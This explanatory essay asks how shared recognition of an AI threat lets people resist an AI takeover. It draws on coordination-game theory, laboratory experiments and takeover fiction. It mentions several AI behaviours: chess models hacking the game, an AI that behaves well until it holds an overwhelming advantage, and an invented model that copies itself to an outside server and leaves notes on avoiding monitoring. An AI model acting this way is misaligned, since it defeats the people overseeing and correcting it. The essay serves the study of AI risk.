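# Shared recognition of an AI threat as a precondition for human resistance

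## What does it mean for people to recognise an AI threat together?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It could happen by force, by stealth or through a gradual handover of decisions that people later find they cannot reverse. Many written accounts describe how it might happen, and they differ widely in how people respond. In some, an AI is openly hostile and people fight it. In others, nobody fights because nothing happens that enough people interpret the same way at the same time.

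Most of these accounts begin with a misaligned AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks from general-purpose AI, defines a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society as a whole. The system need not be malicious. Developers train a modern AI on data and feedback rather than writing its goals line by line, and what it learns can differ from what they meant. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction by a careers-advice organisation, gives two small examples. When researchers told some AI models to win at chess, the models hacked the chess program so that it declared checkmate. Another AI, after training on a racing game in which a shiny coin always lay along the route, learned to go for the coin and sometimes lost the race.

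An AI with almost any long-range goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody shuts the AI down or changes the goal, and if the AI controls more money and computing power. Its developers would object if they noticed it pursuing these things. 80,000 Hours therefore argues that a capable enough system has a reason to behave well until it holds an overwhelming advantage, and that once it used that advantage to take over, people would lose control for good.

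Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI for the chance that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to 80,000 Hours. Among the sceptics whom the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, some think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. The second view is partly a forecast about people, since it assumes that somebody will notice the behaviour, understand it, and get others to act.

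### Why the stories turn on organisation

At the start of a takeover story, people control the off switches, power stations, courts and armies. By the end, they have lost them or cannot use them. The faster this happens, the less the writer has to explain. If an AI goes from harmless to unbeatable in a weekend, nobody has time to respond, so the lack of a response needs no explanation. But if the process takes ten years, the writer has to explain why thousands of people kept building and deploying the systems despite the growing signs of danger.

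Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that slow scenarios mostly skip this step. In two scenarios from 2025, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, he finds that society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. The feedback loops only make the danger worse, and people do not notice and push back. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but they assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. Jedlička contrasts these scenarios with the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–12 and the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s.

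The precedents give Jedlička's argument only limited support. They are evidence that disruptive machines provoke resistance, but he grants that the direct impact of that resistance was often short-lived, so they are poor evidence that it works. The harm was also visible, since a weaver could see the loom and the other weavers it had put out of work. A system that conceals what it is doing, or does damage that nobody can trace, might not provoke such resistance.

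Resistance, in this debate, is organised human action to stop, disable or constrain an AI or its makers, ranging from a shutdown order to armed struggle. Jedlička's milder, present-day examples are strikes and collective bargaining over AI in the creative industries, and attempts to poison training data. The number of people needed varies widely. A handful of engineers with access to a server hall can cut its power, whereas passing a law takes a legislature and a general strike takes millions of people.

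### Private, shared and common knowledge

Whether people act together depends on what each knows about the others as well as about the danger. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of residents of an apartment building who look through cracks in their drapes and see an act of vandalism in the courtyard.

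Suppose only one resident of a block of flats sees a vandal from her window. She has private knowledge, because she knows about the vandal but not whether anyone else does. If every resident sees him from behind her own drapes, they have shared knowledge, but each may still think she is the only witness. Then someone opens a window and shouts about the vandal, loudly enough that nobody could miss it. The residents learn nothing new about him, but they now have common knowledge, which means that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Confronting a vandal is much less risky with thirty neighbours than alone, so the shout can bring the residents out even though seeing him separately did not.

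In an intermediate case, a resident might see a neighbour's face behind the opposite drapes but not be sure that the neighbour has seen her. She then has a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes. A whole group can hold mistaken second-order beliefs. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when, for example, most of the residents want to stop the vandal but each assumes that the rest do not care.

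Authors use different labels. De Freitas and colleagues use "private knowledge" for the case where everyone in the building is behind their drapes, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls it "mutual knowledge". Pinker, in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, warns of a more serious source of confusion. In ordinary English, "common knowledge" often means an open secret, such as that the local police take bribes, which is almost the opposite of the technical sense.

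Taken literally, common knowledge is an infinite list, which nobody can hold in their head. To test what people do instead, De Freitas and colleagues ran a study in which participants watched videos of two security guards who saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or while hiding behind a bookshelf. Participants were then asked about a belief nested eighteen layers deep (he knows that she knows that he knows, and so on). When the guards had seen the spill openly, 89.5% agreed that such a belief was justified, compared with 17.5% when the guards had been hiding. People apparently treat an open event as enough to justify the belief, without working through each layer. The 17.5% credited the hidden guards with knowledge the guards had no grounds for. In the courtyard, the same error could lead someone to go downstairs alone.

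For real groups, a looser condition than strict common knowledge is more useful. People share recognition of an AI threat when enough of them see the AI as a threat, and expect others to see it that way, for them to act together. How many people are needed and how confident they must be depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists have developed weaker versions of common knowledge for much the same reason.

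Recognition requires more than knowing that something happened. Grace (2021), in an essay on whether AI needs the equivalent of a fire alarm, separates common knowledge that an alarm is ringing from common knowledge that there is a fire. People in a building can have the first without the second, and many of them then stay at their desks. Similarly, an AI incident could be on the front page of every newspaper, and everyone could know that everyone else was aware of it, while half the readers were sure that it was a bug.

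### Lead time, clarity, reach and publicity

Warning combines at least four things, though stories about AI takeover tend to treat it as a single quantity that characters get a lot or a little of.

Lead time is how long the sign appears before the AI has a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that no opposition could reverse it. The date of that advantage is easy to fix in a story with a sudden coup, but much harder to fix in stories of slow loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen actively, when systems undermine control, or passively, when people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from open sources, treats it as a matter of degree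 that can build up through drift and dependency. In that kind of story there may be no single day to count back from, so lead time becomes a rough notion.

A sign of an AI threat is clearer when it has fewer innocent explanations. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", among other threats. The system was misaligned in the sense that nobody had intended that output. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes the episode, leaves open whether such behaviour foreshadows anything worse. Clarity also depends on the observer, since a minister may not understand a log file that an engineer finds conclusive.

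A government could lack either lead time or clarity without lacking the other, but the two are easy to confuse because the most frightening scenarios lack both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973 and lists two conditions that would make it worse: few detectable signs, and a rise to power too fast for anyone to prepare.

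Reach means who sees the sign, whether a few engineers, a government or the general public. Publicity means whether those who see it know that the others do. In the building with its drapes drawn, the sign has full reach but no publicity. Relatedly, Grace observes that in a real fire, anyone who hears an alarm can assume that the people nearby hear it too, while someone who notices a little smoke may be the only one who has.

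Two invented cases show how far these can come apart.

In the first case, an engineer finds that the model she is testing has, without being asked, copied itself to a rented server outside the company and left notes there on how later copies can avoid the monitoring. The model is still about three years away from being able to defeat anyone. She tells her manager, and two of the company's lawyers brief two more people separately, asking each not to discuss it with anyone.

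In the second, card payments stop across a continent for forty minutes on a Friday afternoon. Shoppers queue at dead tills and look at one another. The AI that runs the payment network stopped the payments on purpose to find out whether it could, and in two weeks it will have a decisive advantage. The network's operator, in good faith, blames a software update.

| | Copied model | Stopped payments |
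|---|---|---|
| Lead time | About three years | Two weeks |
| Clarity | High: hard to explain innocently | Low: looks like any other outage |
| Reach | Six people | Most of a continent |
| Publicity | Low: the lawyers brief people separately | High: everyone in the queue sees everyone else |

The six people in the first case may be enough. If they can wipe the server and lock the model down, they have resisted successfully without the public ever hearing of it. But if the remedy is a law, or an agreement among rival companies to stop, six people who may not talk to one another can do very little, however good their evidence. The shoppers have the reverse problem. They all know that the tills are down, and they know that everyone else knows it, but that is not the same as recognising an AI threat.

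Nobody in the queue can observe the lead time, either. If the outage had happened three years earlier, it would have looked exactly the same from the shop floor. People living through such events would have to estimate how long they had left, and their estimates could be far too long or far too short.

### What remains to be tested

Resistance may not require shared recognition. The case of the copied model suggests that a very small group is enough for some actions. Grace argues more broadly that groups usually come to act on dangers as evidence accumulates, discussion escalates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, without a single moment when everyone sees the danger. This counts against the need for one dramatic event, but less against the need for shared recognition, which the process Grace describes could produce slowly. Much of the disagreement may be about whether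 that process would be fast enough.

It is also unclear whether shared recognition would be enough, since people can agree about a threat and lack the means to stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recounts that Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 percent six months before the Chilean coup, but this did not keep the army from defecting. Dependence on AI could also leave people unable to stop it. 80,000 Hours imagines AI systems that do so much of the world's work that shutting them down would mean economic collapse. People who all see the threat may still divide over it. Jedlička expects that those whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it against those it has put out of work.

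Stories about AI threats differ in how much shared recognition they take for granted. In a war story, the attack is usually unmistakable and public, and people still have time to organise, whereas a story of quiet defeat leaves out at least one of these conditions. Both kinds of story make assumptions about how real warnings would look and how real people would interpret them, and authors seldom argue for those assumptions.

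## Why can a group that privately sees a danger still fail to act?

Suppose ten officials can each back the emergency shutdown of an AI system, which succeeds if at least six of them do. A backer gains 6 if the shutdown succeeds and loses 4 if it fails (a damaged career, say, with the system still running). An official who abstains gets 0 either way. All ten are sure the danger is real, but they must decide at the same time, without consulting one another.

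Joining the shutdown is worth 6 to an official if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, joining is worth 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4 on average, so an official who goes by that average joins only if p is above 0.4. For the shutdown to succeed, she needs at least five of her nine colleagues to join too. If she thinks each will join with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least five is about 0.27, so she stays out. Her colleagues make the same calculation, and nobody joins. If each official instead thinks each colleague will join with probability 0.6, the chance rises to about 0.73, and all ten join.

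| Chance that each colleague joins | Chance that at least five of nine join | Average result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | −3.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | +3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | +5.0 |

Officials switch from staying out to joining when their guess reaches about 0.46. Their view of the AI is the same in every row, and only their beliefs about one another differ. Experience would not correct those beliefs. Officials who guess 0.4 see nobody join, and officials who guess 0.6 see everybody join, so both groups conclude that their guesses should have been more extreme. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, everyone joining and no one joining, because no official would gain by switching alone in either case.

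In the example so far, officials gain nothing by leaving the work to others, because abstainers get nothing even when the shutdown succeeds. Most real dangers are different, because disabling an AI protects everybody, including those who didn't help. Suppose an abstainer gets 8 from a successful shutdown, since she is as safe as a backer without the trouble of having backed it. If each colleague has a 0.6 chance of joining, joining still yields 3.3 on average, but abstaining now yields about 3.9, because there is a 0.48 chance that six or more of the others will join anyway. An official who is confident that her colleagues will join therefore has a reason to stay out. One stable arrangement has exactly six officials joining, each aware that the shutdown would fail without her. But the group would have to agree on which six, and knowing more about each other's views doesn't tell them how to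 choose.

### What a public event adds

Without free riding, the officials' problem would be solved if an event showed each of them that the others were convinced and ready to join. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis worked out the conditions such an event must meet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Everyone must have reason to believe that the event happened, and the event must give everyone reason to believe that everyone else has that reason too. It must also indicate that the AI is dangerous. Finally, people must share enough background and standards of reasoning, and know that they do, for each to assume that the others will draw the same conclusion. The endless layers of common knowledge then follow from these conditions as a chain of implications.

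For AI, the difficult requirement is shared standards for judging evidence. If a company publishes a log in which its model disables a monitoring tool, an engineer who finds the log damning cannot assume that a minister will too. Publishing the log then makes its contents common knowledge, but not the danger, much as everyone in Grace's example can know that the alarm is ringing without it being common knowledge that there is a fire.

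In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically. The definition starts with the true situation and adds every situation that someone cannot distinguish from it, then every situation that someone cannot distinguish from one of those, and so on. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in all of these situations. Suppose Ana and Ben have both read the full log and are sure the AI is dangerous. Ana cannot rule out that Ben read only the summary, and if he had, he could not rule out that the AI was fine. The situations reached this way therefore include one in which there is no danger, so the danger is not common knowledge between them, even though both are sure of it.

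The game theorist Michael Chwe applied this kind of reasoning to revolts. In his example, four people stand at the north, east, south and west corners of a square. Each will revolt if at least three people do, herself included. Each knows that her two neighbours are equally willing but knows nothing about the person diagonally opposite. Everyone therefore knows of enough willing people, counting herself, yet nobody revolts. The person in the north has to consider that the person in the south might be unwilling. If so, her eastern neighbour would know this, would know nothing about the person in the west, and would stay at home. The person in the north therefore cannot count on her eastern neighbour or, by the same argument, her western one. The other three are in the same position.

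If the same number of links forms a kite instead of a square, with three people who all know one another and a fourth who knows only one of them, the three revolt. The fourth stays home because she cannot see whether the person she knows has enough support. Close friendships tend to produce such triangles, and in Chwe's model they start action faster when a small number of people is enough. Looser acquaintance works better when the action needs many people, because it reaches further. Worried engineers at four AI companies who each compared notes with two counterparts could easily be in the square, where each knows of enough allies but cannot rely on any of them to act.

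### Why confirming a message does not finish the job

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show that people can fail badly to coordinate even when they tell each other what they know and confirm that they have heard. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) analyses a version in which two generals must attack together. The same reasoning applies to an engineer and an operator who must cut the power to a data centre at the same moment.

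Only the engineer can see whether the AI is misbehaving. Beforehand, she and the operator both think there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is misbehaving and both act, each gains 4. Anyone who acts alone, or acts when the AI is fine, loses 6. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.6. When the engineer sees misbehaviour, her computer e-mails the operator's computer. The two computers then keep confirming each other's messages until one goes missing, and each message has a 1% chance of doing so. Each person can see how many messages their own computer has sent, but not whether the last one arrived.

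1. Suppose that the operator has received nothing. Either the AI is fine or the first e-mail went missing, and the chance that the AI is fine is about 99%. He does not act.
2. Suppose that the engineer has seen misbehaviour and sent her e-mail, but no confirmation has come. Either her e-mail went missing (chance 0.01) or it arrived and his confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099). Her own e-mail is slightly the likelier casualty, at 50.3%, and in that case the operator has heard nothing and will not act. The chance that he acts is therefore at most 49.7%. She needs 60%, so she does not act, although she is certain about the AI.
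3. Suppose that the operator has received the e-mail and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. By the same arithmetic there is a 50.3% chance that his confirmation went missing. If so, the engineer is waiting for it and will not act, so he does not act either.
4. The argument repeats for every later message. However many arrive, whoever sent the last one thinks it slightly more likely than not that it never got there.

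After seventeen messages, each of them knows that the AI is misbehaving, knows that the other knows, and so on through many layers. They still act as if no e-mail had been sent. A more reliable network does not help, because as the chance of a lost message shrinks, the figure in the second step only gets closer to 50%. Rubinstein remarked that this conflicts with what anyone would expect people to do.

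The unravelling happens only if the loss from acting alone is bigger than the gain from acting together. With the ten officials' figures, a gain of 6 and a loss of 4, the engineer would need a chance of only 40%, so the 49.7% in the second step would be enough and the argument would stop there.

The failure also depends on a foolish procedure. Morris and Shin point out that the pair would do far better with a single e-mail and no confirmation. The engineer sends it and acts, and the operator acts if he receives it. She is then 99% sure that he will act too, well above the 60% she needs. Silence doesn't lower her confidence, as it did in the long exchange, because she no longer expects a reply. Standing orders that both were bound to follow would also work. So would an arrangement in which both suffered equally if only one acted, provided the danger was likely enough to begin with.

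In another reply, the philosopher Harvey Lederman questions the argument's assumption that both players' perfect rationality is common knowledge. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will simply act on the message, a few messages are enough. This seems to describe most people. But Lederman's reply does not remove the difficulty for larger groups. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) extends Rubinstein's result to more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet together. If people discuss a danger in a string of overlapping committees, each committee could remain unsure whether the next will act.

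Uncertain delays in communication can prevent a group from coordinating, just as lost messages can. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, but it takes either no time or a short, fixed time, and the two generals have no shared clock. Neither is willing to attack before the other, even by a moment. The sender wants to wait until the receiver has certainly started, but the receiver wants to start no sooner than the sender, so no pair of starting times satisfies both.

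### When nearly common knowledge is enough

The single e-mail works because it produces something close to common knowledge. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet made this precise in 1989 with the idea of common p-belief. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines an event as common p-belief when everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks this, and so on. Common knowledge has the same layers, with "knows" in place of "thinks at least p likely". When p is close enough to 1, people can coordinate much as they would with common knowledge. In the e-mail example, the misbehaviour is common 0.99-belief once the message has arrived.

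How high p has to be depends on the stakes, and it can be surprisingly low. Suppose the ten officials have a siren that sounds only when the danger is real, and each has a 0.6 chance of hearing it. An official who hears it, and expects every other hearer to join, has a 0.73 chance of finding the five colleagues she needs, which is more than enough to justify acting. One can therefore defend shared recognition as a practical condition while accepting that strict common knowledge almost never occurs.

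People may fail to act on what they privately know when they have to match each other on a scale instead of choosing yes or no. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, trying to meet on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They would like to meet at the bar when it is dry and at the restaurant when it is wet. One can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is nearly always right. But each shifts his position slightly to allow for a wrong forecast, the other adjusts to that shift, and this continues until both ignore the weather and go to the same fixed spot every time. Two regulators trying to match how tightly they restrict an AI, each with a slightly different reading of the risk, would face similar pressure to adopt a fixed rule that ignores those readings.

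Small differences in what people see hinder coordination even on a yes-or-no choice. Kajii and Morris describe two people who observe nearly the same number, with a small error between them. If the error is small but not zero, an event that depends on the number, such as its lying inside a danger zone, is never common p-belief for any p above one half, even when the number is deep inside the zone. Someone whose reading is at the edge thinks the other person's may well be outside, someone slightly further in has to worry about people at the edge, and the same reasoning extends to readings deep inside the zone. With no error, the event is common knowledge whenever it occurs.

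Economists study such situations as global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) begins with a two-player investment example that also applies to a shutdown. Let θ be the strength of the case for acting. Acting together pays each person θ, acting alone pays θ − 1, and doing nothing pays 0. If both knew θ exactly, each would act when θ was above 1, whatever the other did, and neither would act when θ was below 0. Between 0 and 1, either both or neither might act, and the theory would not predict which.

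Now suppose each person sees θ with a small private error. Someone whose reading is below 0 will not act. Someone whose reading is just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's is below 0. She would gain almost nothing if both acted and would lose if she acted alone, so she does not act either. That discourages people with slightly higher readings, who in turn discourage those above them. A matching argument starts at 1 and works down, since someone just below 1 thinks there is about an even chance that the other will act in any case. Together, the two arguments imply that each person acts only if her reading is above one half. Between 0 and one half, neither acts, even though both would gain by acting together and, if the error is tiny, can be nearly certain of this.

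Morris and Shin show that people in a broad class of such games behave as if every possible turnout among the others were equally likely. For the ten officials, each number of willing colleagues from zero to nine has a one-in-ten chance. The chance that at least five are willing is therefore 0.5, which is above 0.4, so they join. But if the shutdown needed eight backers, each official would need seven colleagues, the chance would be 0.3, and nobody would join a shutdown that all ten wanted. Global games thus predict that whether a group acts on a blurred warning depends on how many people it needs and how much the early ones stand to lose. The prediction requires that some conceivable readings be alarming enough for a person to act alone, and that joining become more attractive as others join, which free riding can reverse.

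An ambiguous AI warning fits this description closely. Specialists at different companies and ministries would each estimate the danger slightly differently. They might all be convinced that acting together was worthwhile and still hold back, because each would need considerably stronger evidence to act separately.

A public statement can change how a group acts even if it contains no news. Financial markets sometimes react sharply when a central banker states the obvious, and Morris and Shin argue that this reaction can be rational because each trader also learns what the other traders have just heard. Similarly, a head of government who repeated what specialists already believed about an AI incident might prompt them to act, and a public reassurance might discourage action just as strongly.

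Private talk is less dependable when the speaker gains from getting the listener to act. In a variant of the two-player game, each player receives a small extra payoff whenever the other acts, whatever she does. Each then has a motive to urge the other to act even when her own evidence is weak, so neither can simply trust the other's report. A company has the same motive when it warns its rivals of a danger and would profit if they paused. If neither player has anything to gain from misleading the other, honest reports can get both to act whenever acting together is worthwhile.

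### Crowds that watch one another

In all these models people have to guess what others will do, but in practice they can often wait and see. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, the point at which she begins to gain more than she loses by acting.

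Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break, but nobody would follow, because nobody would have a threshold of 1. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would describe an enraged mob in the first case and a lone vandal in the second, even though the two crowds would give nearly the same answers to a survey of attitudes.

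People in such a crowd only have to count how many others have joined; they don't need to know what anyone else believes. This is a real objection to the idea that common knowledge must come before collective action, and it applies to the ten officials as well. If they voted one after another in open session, each could reason backwards from the last vote. The last official joins if five have already joined, the one before her joins if four have, and so on back to the first, who can join safely without having to be brave. This works only if each official is confident that those still to vote are convinced of the danger, but it requires much less than a simultaneous secret ballot does.

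A cascade takes time, which people facing an AI with a growing lead might not have. Others must also be able to see the early movers. And a cascade can fail if a single person doesn't join, so anyone who wanted to prevent it would need to placate only that person, if they could find her.

The economist Timur Kuran distinguishes people's private preferences from those they express in public. He used this distinction to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the people who carried them out. Under the communist governments, many people hid their dislike of the system out of fear, so each saw a population that seemed to accept it. Their silence made the governments look far stronger than they were and misled them all about the chances of an uprising. Once enough people lost their fear, each open protester made protest safer for the next person,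 and opposition grew very quickly.

In this account, people already disliked their governments. What changed was how many were willing to show it and how many others they could see doing the same. In 1988, observers and ordinary citizens alike could have mistaken fear for consent. The calm faces in the smoke-filled room experiment may have misled participants in much the same way. People might also hide their opinions about AI out of fear, embarrassment or concern for their salaries. Pollsters can measure whether people privately worry about AI and underestimate how many others do. If both are true, the absence of open resistance would be weak evidence that resistance was impossible.

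However, if hidden thresholds decide the outcome and nobody can observe them, Kuran's theory fits the evidence whether or not a revolution happens. It explains why the revolutions of 1989 were hard to predict, but it does not make the next one easier to predict. Anyone who expects a sudden public revolt against AI because of this theory is assuming a distribution of thresholds that they have not observed.

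### What people do in the laboratory

Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested whether people distinguish between private, shared and common knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the design, in which a baker has to decide whether to make hot dog buns. Making buns pays only if the butcher makes hot dogs, and the butcher does that only when the day's price is high enough.

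The bakers differed in what they knew. In one group, a messenger told the baker the price but not the butcher. In another, he told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew. In a third, the butcher knew that the baker would hear the price, but did not know that the baker was aware of the butcher's knowledge. In the last group, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

About 10% of people with private knowledge tried to coordinate, compared with just under half in the two groups with shared knowledge. The proportion was higher still when a loudspeaker made the information common knowledge. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category and see it as justification for acting with others.

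With shared knowledge, 48% of participants took the risk. That is far more than the gloomier models predict, but it may be too low a rate for a larger group to succeed reliably. Suppose the ten officials joined at the rates in the experiment, which is only a rough guide because the game involved two people and a different risk. With private knowledge, six or more would join about once in 7,000 attempts. With shared knowledge, they would succeed about one time in three. To succeed nine times in ten, each official would need around a 75% chance of joining.

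The price of a hot dog is also unambiguous, so when the baker heard it over the loudspeaker, she could be sure that the butcher had understood it as she had. If a loudspeaker announced an odd and disputed AI incident, people would know who else had heard about it but not how the others had interpreted it. The experiment therefore shows what publicity can do once a warning is clear, and its loudspeaker results probably overstate what publicity would do for an unclear one.

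Experiments on climate cooperation deal with a different kind of doubt, about where the disaster begins. Countries usually have a reason to let others pay for cutting emissions. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that a known tipping point can remove that reason. If the disaster is bad enough and everyone knows exactly where it begins, a country that reduces its effort brings the disaster on everyone, itself included, so the threat gives each country a reason to keep the agreement.

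In a hypothetical example, cooperation breaks down when countries don't know how much effort is needed to prevent a disaster. Ten countries must together supply 100 units of effort, or each will lose 20. Each unit costs 1, and each country supplies ten. A country that supplies only nine saves 1 but loses 20, so it has no reason to cut back. Now suppose the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Supplying one unit less still saves a country 1, but it raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an average loss of 0.2. Each country now has a reason to cut back, even though each unit is worth 2 to the group. Uncertainty has turned the coordination game into a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by contributing less whatever the others do.

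In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups of players would cooperate to avoid crossing a threshold that triggers a disaster. They separately varied whether players knew where the threshold was and whether they knew how much damage crossing it would do. When players knew the location, collective action to avoid the disaster was virtually assured, and uncertainty about the damage made little difference. Uncertainty about the location made cooperation collapse. The players all had the same information and did not doubt that the threshold existed, so a failure of shared recognition cannot explain the result.

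In the invented case, uncertainty becomes too great at a range of 20 units. If the range is narrower, each unit a country supplies lowers its own expected loss by more than the unit costs, so it has a selfish reason to keep contributing. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a dividing line of this kind and tested it in the laboratory. Behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around the line, which suggests that a modest improvement in knowledge could matter a great deal to a group near it and very little to other groups. In related experiments, groups did worst when they did not know the odds of different thresholds. They did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden evenly. Groups also cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

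Nobody knows what level of AI ability, or what degree of dependence on AI, would leave people unable to recover control. Companies and governments might all agree that such a point exists, and know that they agree, yet each still calculate that one more training run is unlikely to cross it. A frightening incident would help if it convinced them that the loss would be larger than they had thought, because each would then be willing to hold back despite greater uncertainty about where the point lies. It would help more directly if it reduced that uncertainty, but an ambiguous incident might do neither.

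## What do stories with an openly hostile AI assume about warning?

In the best-known stories of machine revolt, the people left fighting know who the enemy is. The oldest is Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920). In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer takes over the world. *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels are about a war against Skynet, a computer network. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already won and keep people in a simulated world. "The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in *The Animatrix* (2003), shows how they won. Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) is about people fighting an AI called Archos.

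Each story has an event that leaves no doubt that the machines are hostile, but its timing relative to the AI's decisive advantage differs greatly between stories.

| Story | What makes the hostility plain | Who learns of it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Second Renaissance" | An android kills its owner and stands trial | Everyone | 58 years before the war |
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | Skynet starts a nuclear war | The survivors | With the main attack |
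| *Robopocalypse* | Cars, planes and lifts kill people everywhere | Everyone | With the main attack |
| *R.U.R.* | Leaflets order the Robots to kill all mankind | Robots first, then people | After the Robots have seized weapons and communications |
| *Colossus* | A missile launch, then a worldwide broadcast | Two governments, then everyone | After the computer controls the missiles |
| *The Matrix* | Waking up outside the simulation | A small minority | Long after the defeat |

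### An early alarm

In "The Second Renaissance", people have decades of warning. In 2090 a domestic android kills its owner, who had threatened it, and a mechanic ordered to deactivate it. At its trial it pleads self-defence, saying it did not want to die. Riots follow, and governments that fear a rebellion destroy millions of robots. The surviving machines build their own nation, Zero One, whose factories gradually take over world industry. The United Nations refuses it membership, agrees on a blockade and in 2148 attacks it with nuclear weapons.

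The governments in this story recognise a threat together, have a place to meet, and carry out what they decide, but they still lose. According to Collar's synopsis of *The Animatrix*, the bombs have relatively little effect on the machines, and human forces are no match for the armies Zero One sends in reply. People then black out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, but this also fails.

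The threat people saw in 2090 may not have been real, but shared recognition can make people act whether or not it is accurate. One android had killed to save itself, while the rest had been content to serve, and Zero One later sent ambassadors to ask for a peaceful settlement. The film is narrated by the machines' own archive, so viewers get the winners' version, in which the purge and the bombing created the enemy that people feared.

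### An alarm that comes with the attack

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks before the public knows it is a threat. An essay hosted by Rhizome, a digital-art organisation, quotes the screenplay, in which three billion people die on 29 August 1997 and the survivors then fight the machines. According to the essay, Skynet's creators had tried to destroy it after it became self-aware, and it fought back. A few specialists therefore recognised the danger before everyone else, but their response started the war.

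It is less clear whether survivors knew on the day itself that an AI had attacked them, since a missile launched by a computer looks the same from the ground as one launched by a government. In *The Terminator*, any doubt ends when the machines herd survivors into extermination camps, where John Connor starts the resistance. The resistance is close to victory by 2029, so Skynet's first strike cannot have given it a decisive advantage. The plot depends on Skynet killing three billion people in a day and then failing to kill the rest over the next thirty-two years.

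*Robopocalypse* has a period of warning before the main attack, but the warnings are unclear. A household robot kills a worker in a frozen-yogurt shop. In Tokyo, an android nearly strangles an elderly man after a repairman has altered its programming as a prank, so the attack can be blamed on the prank. Archos, the hostile AI, is in fact staging such attacks to measure how people respond, much as the AI in the invented payments case stopped the tills to find out whether it could. When a congresswoman proposes a law on defence against robots, Archos has a doll attack her daughter. The main attack, later called Zero Hour, comes some months afterwards. Driverless cars hunt pedestrians, planes crash onto busy streets and lifts drop their passengers. Everyone then recognises the threat, but civilisation collapses almost at once.

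The survivors still cannot fight together, because Archos blocks satellite communication. They stay in small, isolated groups until an English teenager destroys the tower that carries the jamming signal. Two years after Zero Hour, the groups combine, and they win with the help of androids that have broken free of Archos. Each survivor could safely assume that the others saw the machines as enemies. But they had no way to agree on a time and place, so more publicity about the danger would not have helped them.

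### An alarm that comes too late

When the Robots' leaflets reach the island factory in *R.U.R.*, the Robots already hold the world's firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The factory's managers discover that Robots have surrounded the house and captured the gunboat the managers meant to escape on. The managers electrify the garden railing and kill a few attackers, but the Robots capture the power station and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who works with his hands. In the epilogue, the Robots tell him they have searched the whole world and found no other human.

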